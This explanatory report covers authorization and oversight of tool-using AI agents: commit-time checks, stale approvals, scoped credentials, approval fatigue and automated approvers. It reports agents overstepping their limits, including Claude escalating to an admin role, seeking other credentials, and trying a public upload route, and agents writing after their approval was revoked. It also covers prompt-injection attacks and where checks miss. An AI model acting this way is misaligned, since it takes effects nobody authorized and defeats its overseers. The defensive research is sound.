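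Many rules depend on judgments, such as whether an email contains private information. A check that uses a fallible judge has to trade misses against wrong blocks, however it combines the same information. Ray tested 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. With the threshold set to miss at most 10% of attacks, Gemma-2-9B wrongly blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a limit of 5%, the method set every model's threshold to block everything, because 35 attacks were too few to guarantee so low a miss rate.

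The check in Claude Code shows the same trade-off in a product. Anthropic reports that its quick first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of the actions in a set of 52 real oversteps by Claude. Adding a slower second stage, which reviews whatever the first one flags, cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize it to overwrite the project's history. These figures don't measure the rate of unauthorized effects, which also depends on how often Claude attempts unauthorized actions.

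Blocking an action also changes what an agent does next. It may give up, find a permitted route, or try something worse. Two agents that behave identically without a check can behave very differently with one, and Ray proves that no analysis of unchecked runs alone can always predict how an agent will behave with a check. This makes the calculations for System A less reliable, because they depend on the assumption that its model would propose the same actions with the check switched off.

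Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with and without a strict authorization check. The check cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened in 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check and 5 succeeded only with it. A more lenient check helped less there, with 29 attacks succeeding only without it and 22 only with it. Ray recommends that evaluators run the same tasks with and without the check, and state whether the agent can see that it has been blocked.

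Retries also affect the count of proposals. When Claude Code's check refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and may try again until it reaches three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that attempts one forbidden deletion three times therefore adds three unauthorized candidate actions to the total. Without a check, its first attempt would have succeeded and added only one. To compare the two models, an evaluator should count first attempts separately from retries.

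## Approval of one exact effect at the moment it happens

An authorization check that refuses every action without an approval can still let an unauthorized one through, because a genuine approval may not cover what actually happens. Suppose the organiser approves cancelling this Tuesday's meeting. If the harness then sends the identifier of the whole series, the effect is broader than what she approved. If it sends the right identifier but she has since handed the meeting over to a colleague, the approval is stale because she no longer has the right to cancel.

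Acting on a stale approval is a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which software checks a fact, the fact changes, and the software acts as though it hadn't. *Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of such failures in language-model agents. It used 66 tasks, and its three countermeasures together reduced the share of runs with this weakness only from 12% to 8%. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes later work that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change after an agent has planned what to do on it.

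This failure can happen without an attacker. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits when two agents each propose to spend 1 more. Each proposal fits the limit on its own, so both pass the check, and the team spends 11. If a person takes an hour to approve one payment, other agents can use up the money during that time.

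### Approving a description or approving an action

European rules for online payments tie each approval to one effect. The code that a customer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee she sees, and a change to either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to agents in *Approve What, Exactly?*. They argue that an approval protects an action only if it is tied to the exact action that executes and a compromised agent can't produce it. They examined ten of the software frameworks in which agents run and were able to measure whether an action could change after approval in eight of them. In four of those eight, it could.

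An approver also needs to see the action itself. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden recipient. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's own description of it, and all 15 refused it when they read a card that trusted software had produced from the actual call. Across all the attacks, the card raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. It also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human approver would do.

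Even an accurate description of one action can leave out its combined effect with earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore recommends showing the approver the user's original restriction and the combined effect, along with the exact tool and recipient. If the arguments change after the review, the software should check again.

Mismatched and stale approvals have both occurred in released products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for faults that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, nothing changed after the approval, but the approval didn't cover what ran. For example, a user approved a command with certain arguments and the product ran it with others, or the user approved it for one computer and it ran on another. In the other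 five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

The selection excluded forged approvals and errors in reading commands, so each case involves a real approval, allowlist or policy and an effect it did not cover. But 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection does not show how often such faults occur. The 12 mismatches still matter to evaluators because a test that only changes facts between check and use would miss them.

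### Five conditions for one effect

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. At the commit point, the last moment at which the system can withhold an effect, at least one complete and current justification must authorize that exact effect. A justification has five parts:

J = (g, P, O, b, e)

| Part | What must hold at the commit point | When the assistant cancels Tuesday's meeting |
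|---|---|---|
| Live grant (g) | Someone entitled to approve the whole effect has done so and hasn't withdrawn the approval | The organiser's approval still stands |
| Current premises (P) | The facts on which the approval depends are still true | She is still the organiser |
| Finished dependencies (O) | Every step that had to come first is complete | She has phoned the client she wanted to tell first |
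| Exact binding (b) | The request has the target, operation and content that the approval covers | The call carries the identifier of Tuesday's occurrence |
| Eligible path (e) | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the route by which the request arrived | The user hasn't stopped this run of the assistant |

Different services usually hold these facts. An approval service records whether the grant still stands, the calendar stores who the organiser is, and the harness tracks whether the run is still active. Checking only the calendar would miss a withdrawn approval, because withdrawing it changes nothing in the calendar.

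The full rule adds three requirements about where the facts come from:

valid(J) = complete ∧ trusted ∧ coherent ∧ live(g) ∧ current(P) ∧ ready(O) ∧ bound(b) ∧ eligible(e)

A justification is complete if it contains every part the policy requires. Each policy must require a grant and a binding, but it can leave out the other three where they don't apply. A justification is trusted if each claim comes from a service entitled to make it, which excludes the agent. It is coherent if all its claims belong to the same justification.

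### How two approvals can add up to one that nobody gave

An example from Santos-Grueiro shows why the rule needs coherence. An agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42. The ticket is at version 7 when its owner gives approval 3. Someone then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version. Later the owner revokes approval 4, but nobody has revoked approval 3.

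| | Does the approval still stand? | Does it concern the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it concerns version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| A mixture of the two | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

A check that tests each condition separately looks for a live approval and for a claim about the current version of the ticket. It finds both, and both are authentic. But the live approval is for an older version, and the owner has revoked approval 4, which was for the current version, possibly because of what the edit added.

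Commit-time authorization requires a single justification that meets every condition, whereas the faulty check lets different justifications meet different conditions. Software can enforce this requirement by attaching the justification's identifier to each claim and refusing any set of claims whose identifiers differ. If the owner restored approval 4, the agent could change the ticket under that approval's complete justification, but the software would still refuse claims mixed from different justifications.

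Computer-checked proofs show that every justification the rule accepts contains a live approval given at the ticket's current version. The proofs assume that the policy includes the version among its premises, that the services issue claims honestly and that no two justifications share an identifier. In a constructed test with LangChain, a framework for building agents, the software refused such a mixture but applied the change when the identifier comparison was switched off. Santos-Grueiro found no mixed approvals among the 17 advisories, so the example shows a logical gap in separate checks, not a known incident.

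### Checking and changing in one step

The service has to check all five conditions and make the change in one atomic operation, which nothing else can interrupt. Otherwise, someone can revoke the approval between the check and the change. Santos-Grueiro compared four methods on three small systems, testing each method on 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized cases. Rechecking the resource shortly before the change let 9 of the 12 unauthorized effects through, while checking the full rule inside the atomic operation let none through. Every method allowed all 12 authorized effects.

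An atomic check is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. In that case, Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, has the approval service issue a reservation, which covers one exact effect, works once and soon expires. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested a similar single-use grant with 32 simultaneous attempts to use it, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 100 trials. A reservation can remain valid briefly after the approval behind it is revoked. In one test, the owner revoked the approval at tick 11 of a simulated clock, but the reservation ran until tick 12. The service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

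With reservations, the whole path from checking the evidence to making the change typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds on a desktop computer and on cloud machines. CommitGate added less than 1 millisecond on average, compared with a simpler program that checked the same evidence. Competition for one record is a bigger drawback than this delay. When 16 workers held reservations for the same version of a ticket, the first write changed the version and the service refused the other 15.

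### What agents do when an approval lapses

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice that their approval has lapsed and stop by themselves, using five models on 18 tasks in which an agent reads a record, prepares a change and writes it. The prompt allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the runs in which the service had no protection and an agent completed the task through an unauthorized effect.

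| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests. The design explains part of the result when agents received no signal, because they could detect only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. But even among those 14, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8 tasks without authority and Gemma completed 13.

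A notice helped every model. Qwen's figure stayed high mainly because it often sent the write together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. Even an agent that always looks up the status will miss a revocation that comes after its last lookup, so the service still has to check.

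In a study using OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, agents fixed two old bugs in a software library, tested the code and published it to production. In some runs, after the agent had read the production approval, the owner revoked it without notice. When the release service checked only that the code and its target were unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made all 12 writes for which approval had been revoked. When the service also checked the approval, it stopped all 12 of these writes and allowed all 12 writes in runs without a revocation.

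The zero follows directly from the check, so the agents' behaviour is more informative. None of them looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. All the code they published passed its tests, including the unauthorized releases. After the service refused to release to production, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in one. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

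Ordinary scoring can miss changes an agent makes after its permission is revoked. In three τ-bench tasks, the owner revoked permission just before the agent's first change. Four models completed all three tasks anyway, and the benchmark gave all 12 runs full marks because it checked only the final database.

### The objection that stale doesn't mean unsafe

An agent can make one of its approvals stale by acting on another. In a LangChain test, all five models sent two writes together, both approved at version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected service refused the second. The service applied the written policy correctly, but the only change since approval was the first write, which the reviewer had also approved.

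Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that refusing every outdated proposal blocks a lot of harmless work. Suppose an agent proposes to release a dataset that has passed validation. A later audit note or failed validation would give the record a new version number and make the proposal outdated, but only the failed validation would make the release unsafe.

To measure the difference, the researchers paired harmful changes with harmless ones across 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. They made each change between the agent's reading of the record and its write to a real database, and compared three checks:

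| The check refuses if | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| The record has a new version | 80% | 0% |
| A listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% |

With no check, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe. The percentages for harmless changes depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose. In a busier test with 16 programs changing records at random, the version check wrongly refused 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when 70% were harmless.

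The objection holds against crude checks, but the more precise condition check can miss hazards that nobody listed as conditions. The researchers added five such hazards, including an approval that expires and a new job that starts using a file the agent is about to delete. The condition check missed all five, while the version check stopped the three that altered the record. A version check therefore gives some protection against changes the designer didn't foresee.

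A version check also has to take the version number from the harness's own record of what the agent read. No unsafe writes occurred when the check used that record. When it used the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the new version.

Commit-time authorization doesn't require the crude check. Its premises can be a version number or particular facts. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, limiting the premises to the facts behind each effect allowed all nine harmless cases that a service-wide counter blocked. The objection is therefore about which premises a policy should contain.

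### Checking only the facts that matter

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the conditions that justify each action an agent proposes. When something changes, the system rechecks only the conditions that the change could affect. In the paper's example, an agent with a £100 limit proposes to refund £80 for a defective product. All the changes below alter a version number, but only three undermine the justification for the refund.

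| Change before the refund | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | Continue |
| A correction shows that there was no defect | Reconsider the task |
| The limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

The researchers ran 15 such cases a total of 210,000 times. A system that restarted after any change did so in all 84,000 runs where the original action was still safe, while the selective system restarted in none of them. Neither system released an unsafe action. The researchers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the result shows that the mechanism works when the conditions are correct.

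Approval of an exact effect fails about as often as the check omits a critical condition. Deleting the link to the one critical condition in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases caused the system to wrongly release 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of them. The facts that the approval relies on must also be checked in the same atomic operation that carries out the effect. In one scripted sequence, the refund policy changed after the check. The database made the refund in all 100 repetitions when it compared only the order's version, and refused it in all 100 when it also compared the policy's version.

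Rechecking can waste a person's decision, even when it prevents an unsafe effect. Peng and Wu simulated payments that waited one second for approval while other payments drew on the same budget. With rechecking alone, other payments used up the money first, and every pending approval was lost. Setting the money aside during the wait preserved every approval, but with 64 teams the share of unrelated payments completed in that second fell from 18.0% to 12.4%. Asking for approval again adds requests, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that too many requests lead people to grant broad standing approvals.

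### Rejecting and rerunning

Salas replies to the objection by accepting some wasted work. If a change affects a proposal, the agent discards the attempt and anything built on it, loads the current facts and rules, and starts again from a checkpoint. An agent that has worked for hours can lose substantial computing time this way, but more frequent checkpoints reduce the loss.

The agent doesn't have to repeat every check when something changes. In a simulated supplier approval, a tax rule changed after the checks were complete. Only the tax check ran again, and the legal and security checks remained valid. This worked in all three runs, although Salas had written the process and its dependencies. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports a similar result for payments. A live check refused all 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated authority, while a check that was never updated refused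 none. Legitimate recovery succeeded in all 16 cases where authority was still valid and in all 16 where the agent first refreshed outdated facts.

How an agent responds to a refusal depends on the information the refusal includes. Zheng and colleagues blocked small open models in cases where no retry was safe. The models tried again 48.2% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they saw the current record, to 5.2% when they also learned that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when they learned which condition.

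Selective checking reduces the number of refusals, and rerunning deals with the rest. A version check is often the better choice when an attempt takes seconds, because a needless rerun wastes little time and the check may catch an unlisted hazard. When an attempt takes hours and other people keep editing the same records, it makes sense to list the conditions and test whether the list is complete.

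### Invalid commits and retained valid ones

An evaluator needs a pair of measures at the commit point too. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, defines them as

invalid-commit rate = Pr(commit | the action is no longer authorized)

valid retention = Pr(commit | the action is still authorized).

Here "commit" means the effect takes place. The invalid-commit rate is a check's miss rate at the commit point, and valid retention is 100% minus the check's wrong-block rate.

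The same measures can describe a model's own decisions. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the software told each model whether a required fact had become invalid, and the model had to choose whether to go ahead or stop.

| Model | Went ahead when a fact was invalid | Went ahead when all was in order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 (96%) | 54 of 54 (100%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 (0%) | 25 of 54 (46%) |
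| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 (2%) | 0 of 54 (0%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 (6%) | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 (0%) | 22 of 54 (41%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no invalid commits, but it also stopped in all 54 cases where everything was in order. Its stated reason was that the facts needed to be checked again, which the test didn't allow, so its retention might be much higher in ordinary work.

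Shu's own system issues a single-use code when it approves an action. The code covers the exact action and the state of the authorization, and the service checks that both still match at the commit point. Shu tested it on 10,302 proposed actions. A separate program changed the circumstances after approval, which left 5,899 actions valid and made 4,403 invalid.

| What the service compares at the commit point | Invalid-commit rate | Valid retention |
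|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| The action | 60.5% | 100% |
| The state of the authorization | 39.0% | 100% |
| Both | 0% | 100% |

An earlier version refused valid actions because it required the authorization record to keep the same internal identifier, even when another system had replaced the record with an equivalent one. Shu removed that requirement and tried the new version on a broader set of tests by other researchers. It allowed all 700 harmless actions, but it let invalid effects through in 25% of 2,560 attacks, while the system those researchers had designed the tests for let none through. Most of the new version's failures involved facts that Shu's code didn't cover, such as where data had come from and who had signed an intermediate step.

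## Why the separation is hard to enforce

A check at the commit point controls only the effects that pass through it. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers controlled the only route to the effect and wrote the policy themselves. A company that deploys an agent usually connects it to older systems with many routes, broad credentials and incomplete rules, and relies on busy people to approve whatever the rules don't cover.

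### A check on every route

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored data. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. If an office assistant can change a calendar through its calendar tool, a shell command or another agent, checking only the calendar tool does not meet this requirement.

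It is hard to show that a system enforces the separation, because the designer has to have anticipated every route by which an agent could act without permission. Unguarded routes also tend to go unnoticed, since people rarely try improper routes in normal use. Agents are more likely to find one, because they often look for another way when the first one fails. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The company's check covered that route too and blocked the attempt.

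Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank customers that did not check authorization in every service. The bank's rule was that nobody may read or change a sensitive customer's data without verified authorization. The check for deposit accounts worked correctly and had passed its tests, but services for loans, brokerage accounts and client records were added later and never called it. More tests of the check itself would not have revealed the fault. Microsoft found it by generating test conversations from the general rule, varying the type of record, the request and the pressure from the customer.

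Microsoft then compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts:

| Version | Forbidden behaviour that occurred | Permitted behaviour that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% | 0% |
| Agent with a more defensive prompt | 6% | 0% |
| Agent with one rule for all services | 0% | 0% |

The new rule checks the risk tier in each record, so it covers a new service without new code if that service reports the tier. But in the part of the rule that Microsoft published, a record without a tier counts as standard, so a service that omitted the field would escape the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would instead refuse access unless something establishes permission. Under that principle, a service that omitted the field would stop working until someone fixed it, which is inconvenient but makes the omission hard to overlook.

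Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, state the requirement formally. The routes to an action a are closed if

Closed(a) ⟺ for every available path π: π ∼ a ⇒ Governed(π, a) ∨ Denied(π).

Here π ∼ a means that path π can produce an effect equivalent to a. Governed(π, a) means the path goes through the authorization procedure for a, and Denied(π) means the system blocks the path. The condition is false if even one such path is neither governed nor denied.

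The researchers ran 1,628 stress tests on their own system and found 11 bypasses. All 11 came from the 748 tests of indirect routes, such as fallbacks and programs started by other programs. The other 880 tests, which used the direct route, malformed requests, or stale or wrongly scoped tokens, found none.

Li and colleagues responded by promising prevention only where their audit had found the routes closed, which covered 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements in their main benchmark (44%). For the others, the agent acts in an isolated workspace, and the system checks the result before accepting it. This is a sensible remedy when the workspace can contain an action's effects, but not for actions such as sending an email, which can't be undone.

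*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), another personal draft, offers a test for any check meant to control an effect. If an agent can skip the check and still produce the effect, the check does not control it.

### Credentials that allow more than the task needs

An agent with fewer credentials has fewer ways to cause an unwanted effect. But many agents hold standing credentials, which stay valid for a whole session or longer and cover much more than the current task.

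Agents can also extend their own access. Anthropic reports that when Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The check detected the mismatch. In another incident Anthropic describes, an agent encountered a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials, which might have belonged to a different task.

The best remedy is to issue access for one request at a time. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that keeps credentials away from the model and issues a capability token for each approved call. In its banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must already hold a token for reading the balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the recipient's name comes only from a document the agent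 has read, the system refuses the payment.

These conditions matter more than the short lifetime. In one scenario, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while an agent with standing access made all three. A version that limited only how long and how often a credential worked allowed eight calls before reaching its limit, because an expiry time applies equally to the user's payment and an attacker's. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33.2% of 949 tasks without AgentCap and in none with it. The figures come from one run of each setup.

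### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Even narrow tokens can permit a series of individually harmless actions with a harmful result. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tools. The first reads a secret key and keeps it in shared memory, the second writes the shared memory to a log, and the third sends the log to a debugging service. Each tool works as intended, but together they send the key to a service that doesn't need it. A check that evaluates each call separately would allow all three.

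Delegation between agents can have the same result. In one of Das's examples, an agent that is only allowed to search passes its work to a second agent that is allowed to run shell commands. Neither agent uses a tool outside its own list, but the first agent's task can now be carried out with shell commands.

The check may also rely on a wrong assumption about what a tool does. A model chooses tools by their descriptions, and nothing forces a description to match the code. Santra and colleagues describe a weather tool that returns a forecast but also sends stored credentials to a third party. They cite earlier studies that found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases. Many of these mismatches may be unintentional, since code often changes after someone writes its description.

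ACaM analyses an agent's source code before deployment. It maps which tools read and write which data stores, then uses the map to trace secrets and untrusted text. It uses a language model only for questions that conventional program analysis can't settle, such as whether a line of code is meant to check the user's privileges, and the model's answers can't override the results of that analysis.

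When the researchers planted leaks in copies of real agents, ACaM reconstructed them with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the best method that used only a language model. In 43 unmodified public agents, it found 123 paths by which an agent could run untrusted code or expose credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists, but this does not show how often an agent would follow one. ACaM can't read the code of remote services, so it marks them as unknown rather than safe.

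AgentCap uses a simpler run-time rule that stops an agent from holding certain pairs of tokens in the same session. Its customer-service policy has eight capabilities and forbids six of the 28 possible pairs, so no allowed combination lets an agent both read sensitive data and send it outside. However, this also blocks some legitimate tasks, such as emailing a customer a copy of her own record, which requires both abilities.

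### Facts the policy leaves out

With GPT-4o, 5.1% of the AgentDojo attacks still succeeded against AgentCap. Some aimed only to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In the others, the software enforced the policy as written, but either the policy did not protect the argument that the attacker chose, or the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

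A longer policy helps only if software can test the missing fact. Microsoft's banking agent had a second weakness: customers could claim authority that nobody had verified and press the agent to act on it. No field in the data distinguished these requests from legitimate ones. Microsoft therefore tried a classifier, a model that assesses the meaning of a request, and compared it with a stricter prompt on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the forbidden behaviour. With the stricter prompt, the agent failed on 47% of the permitted behaviour. With the classifier, the failure rate stayed at 27%, the same as before the change, which still needs attention.

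In Li and colleagues' system, a requirement becomes a hard rule only if trusted software can verify it. Vague, subjective or conflicting requirements remain advice to the agent. A bank could enforce "no transfers above $500" this way, but not "be careful with large transfers".

Sometimes software can collect the missing fact before the decision. In a case from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asked Claude Code to deploy a project with a particular tool. The agent proposed that command, and Claude Code's automated check allowed it. Neither the request nor the command mentioned that the tool would also replace a source file with a comment. The system in *Shall We Approve?* ran the command in a sandbox first, and its approver saw the change and refused the command. The agent then completed the deployment safely by copying the files itself.

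### People who approve almost everything

When the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, many systems ask a person. Two agent developers, Perplexity and Anthropic, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of this approach, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). People who see many similar prompts start to approve them without reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, compares a system that asks for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second system's reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one too, even though that system appears to offer more oversight.

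Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the rates don't prove that users are careless. The company's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, is better evidence. The testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but most testers approved the command even at the start. They may have been less careful than they would be at work because they were not working on their own projects.

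Users who tire of permission prompts often switch them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against interpreting this behaviour as trust, because people may approve repeatedly out of habit or under time pressure.

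Letting users set rules in advance didn't help in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. One group reviewed every action for approval, another saw only the actions a model had flagged, and the third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

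| Group | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model flags some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The third group could have decided in advance what the agent was allowed to do, but its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make them stricter. Only the difference in blocking between the first and third groups remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

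Some of these approvals were probably real decisions, so the result is less alarming than it looks. A user who reads that the agent proposes to add $12 of travel insurance and agrees has authorized the purchase, even though her original request didn't include it. Yan's data don't show which approvals were decisions like this and which were careless clicks.

A more promising remedy is to ask for approval less often and on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People seem to engage more with plans, though approving a plan does not determine exactly what each later step will do. For organisations that employ reviewers, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating them between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from what they approve.

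### Automated approvers

Anthropic responded by letting a model make most of these decisions. In August 2026, it made the check described earlier, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither those explanations nor instructions planted in the results can sway its decision. But without the results, the model can't verify whether the agent looked up the identifier of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

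The miss rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test of Claude Code's check | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real oversteps by Claude | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks by the firm Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The first figure comes closest to ordinary use, but it is based on nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Most of these tests used clearly harmful actions, and it is harder to judge an action when it is unclear whether the user permitted it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 prompts in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the extent of the action or the risk is not. According to Yan's summary of the results, automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went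 beyond what the user had allowed.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

The evidence supports replacing habitual clicking with such a check, but not replacing careful review. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

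### What enforcement costs

Permission checks add little delay when ordinary software makes the decision. Each of AgentCap's checks takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. The approver in *Shall We Approve?*, a language model that reads a report of the command's effects, typically takes 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each, which adds up to a long delay when an agent makes hundreds of calls.

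Blocking harmless work is often a larger problem. On harmless tasks, AgentCap lowered completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. But enforcement can also improve results if the agent learns what went wrong. The system in *Who Holds the Pen?* raised the average pass rate across seven models from 61.1% to 73.1% by checking their work and letting them repair it. The agents also used about 53% more tokens and took 24% longer.

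Someone also has to write and maintain the policy. For each tool, an AgentCap policy specifies the action, the resource, the permitted purposes and the arguments that need protection. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of tools, since 11 capabilities form 55 pairs and 100 would form 4,950. Mistakes can block legitimate work as well as allow attacks. In the customer-service policy, the rules for deleting a customer contradicted each other, so no agent could have received permission to delete one. The system's analyser found the error before deployment.

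Language models can help write policies, but not yet reliably enough to work alone. Yan built a tool that uses each function's description to sort the function into plain categories such as "delete" or "spend", so that a user can set one rule for a whole category. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the tool failed to block 14% of the functions in the category and wrongly blocked 4% of those outside it.

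### Less enforcement for reversible actions

The time approvals take is a reason to check an action less strictly when someone can undo it. If one file edit in 200 is unwanted and takes two minutes to reverse, the expected loss is 0.6 seconds per edit, so an 8-second approval takes far more time than it saves. But if one database command in 2,000 destroys data that takes 40 hours to rebuild, the expected loss is 72 seconds per command, and the same approval would be worth the time even if it prevented only a quarter of these accidents.

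Claude Code follows this reasoning. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without the automated check, because developers can review the edits in version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Deployments and deletions outside the project still go to the check. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that each permission prompt show human approvers whether the user could recover from the action.

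This argument has limits, because an edit is reversible only while someone can still notice it and restore the old version, and it may have other effects in the meantime. If an agent edits a script without a check and then runs it, an edit that was harmless on its own becomes part of a more dangerous action. Claude Code's check therefore covers what the agent wrote to the file when the agent asks to run it. A test should still record an unwanted edit as unauthorized, even though the product allows it.

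Whether an action is reversible can also depend on when the agent takes it. A command that discards recent changes can destroy a day's work unless the developer has already saved those changes in version control. Claude Code's check now receives the state of the project before it evaluates such a command.

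## When a test reaches real systems

Testers let agents in a sandbox try things that nobody would permit outside it. In cybersecurity tests, they ask a model to break into computers and usually switch off the safeguards that would stop a released model from doing so. This is safe only if the agent can't reach anyone else's computers. In several tests in 2026, agents could reach them because the testers had described the limits in a prompt without enforcing them, or had assumed they were in place.

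### Four incidents in tests that were meant to be offline

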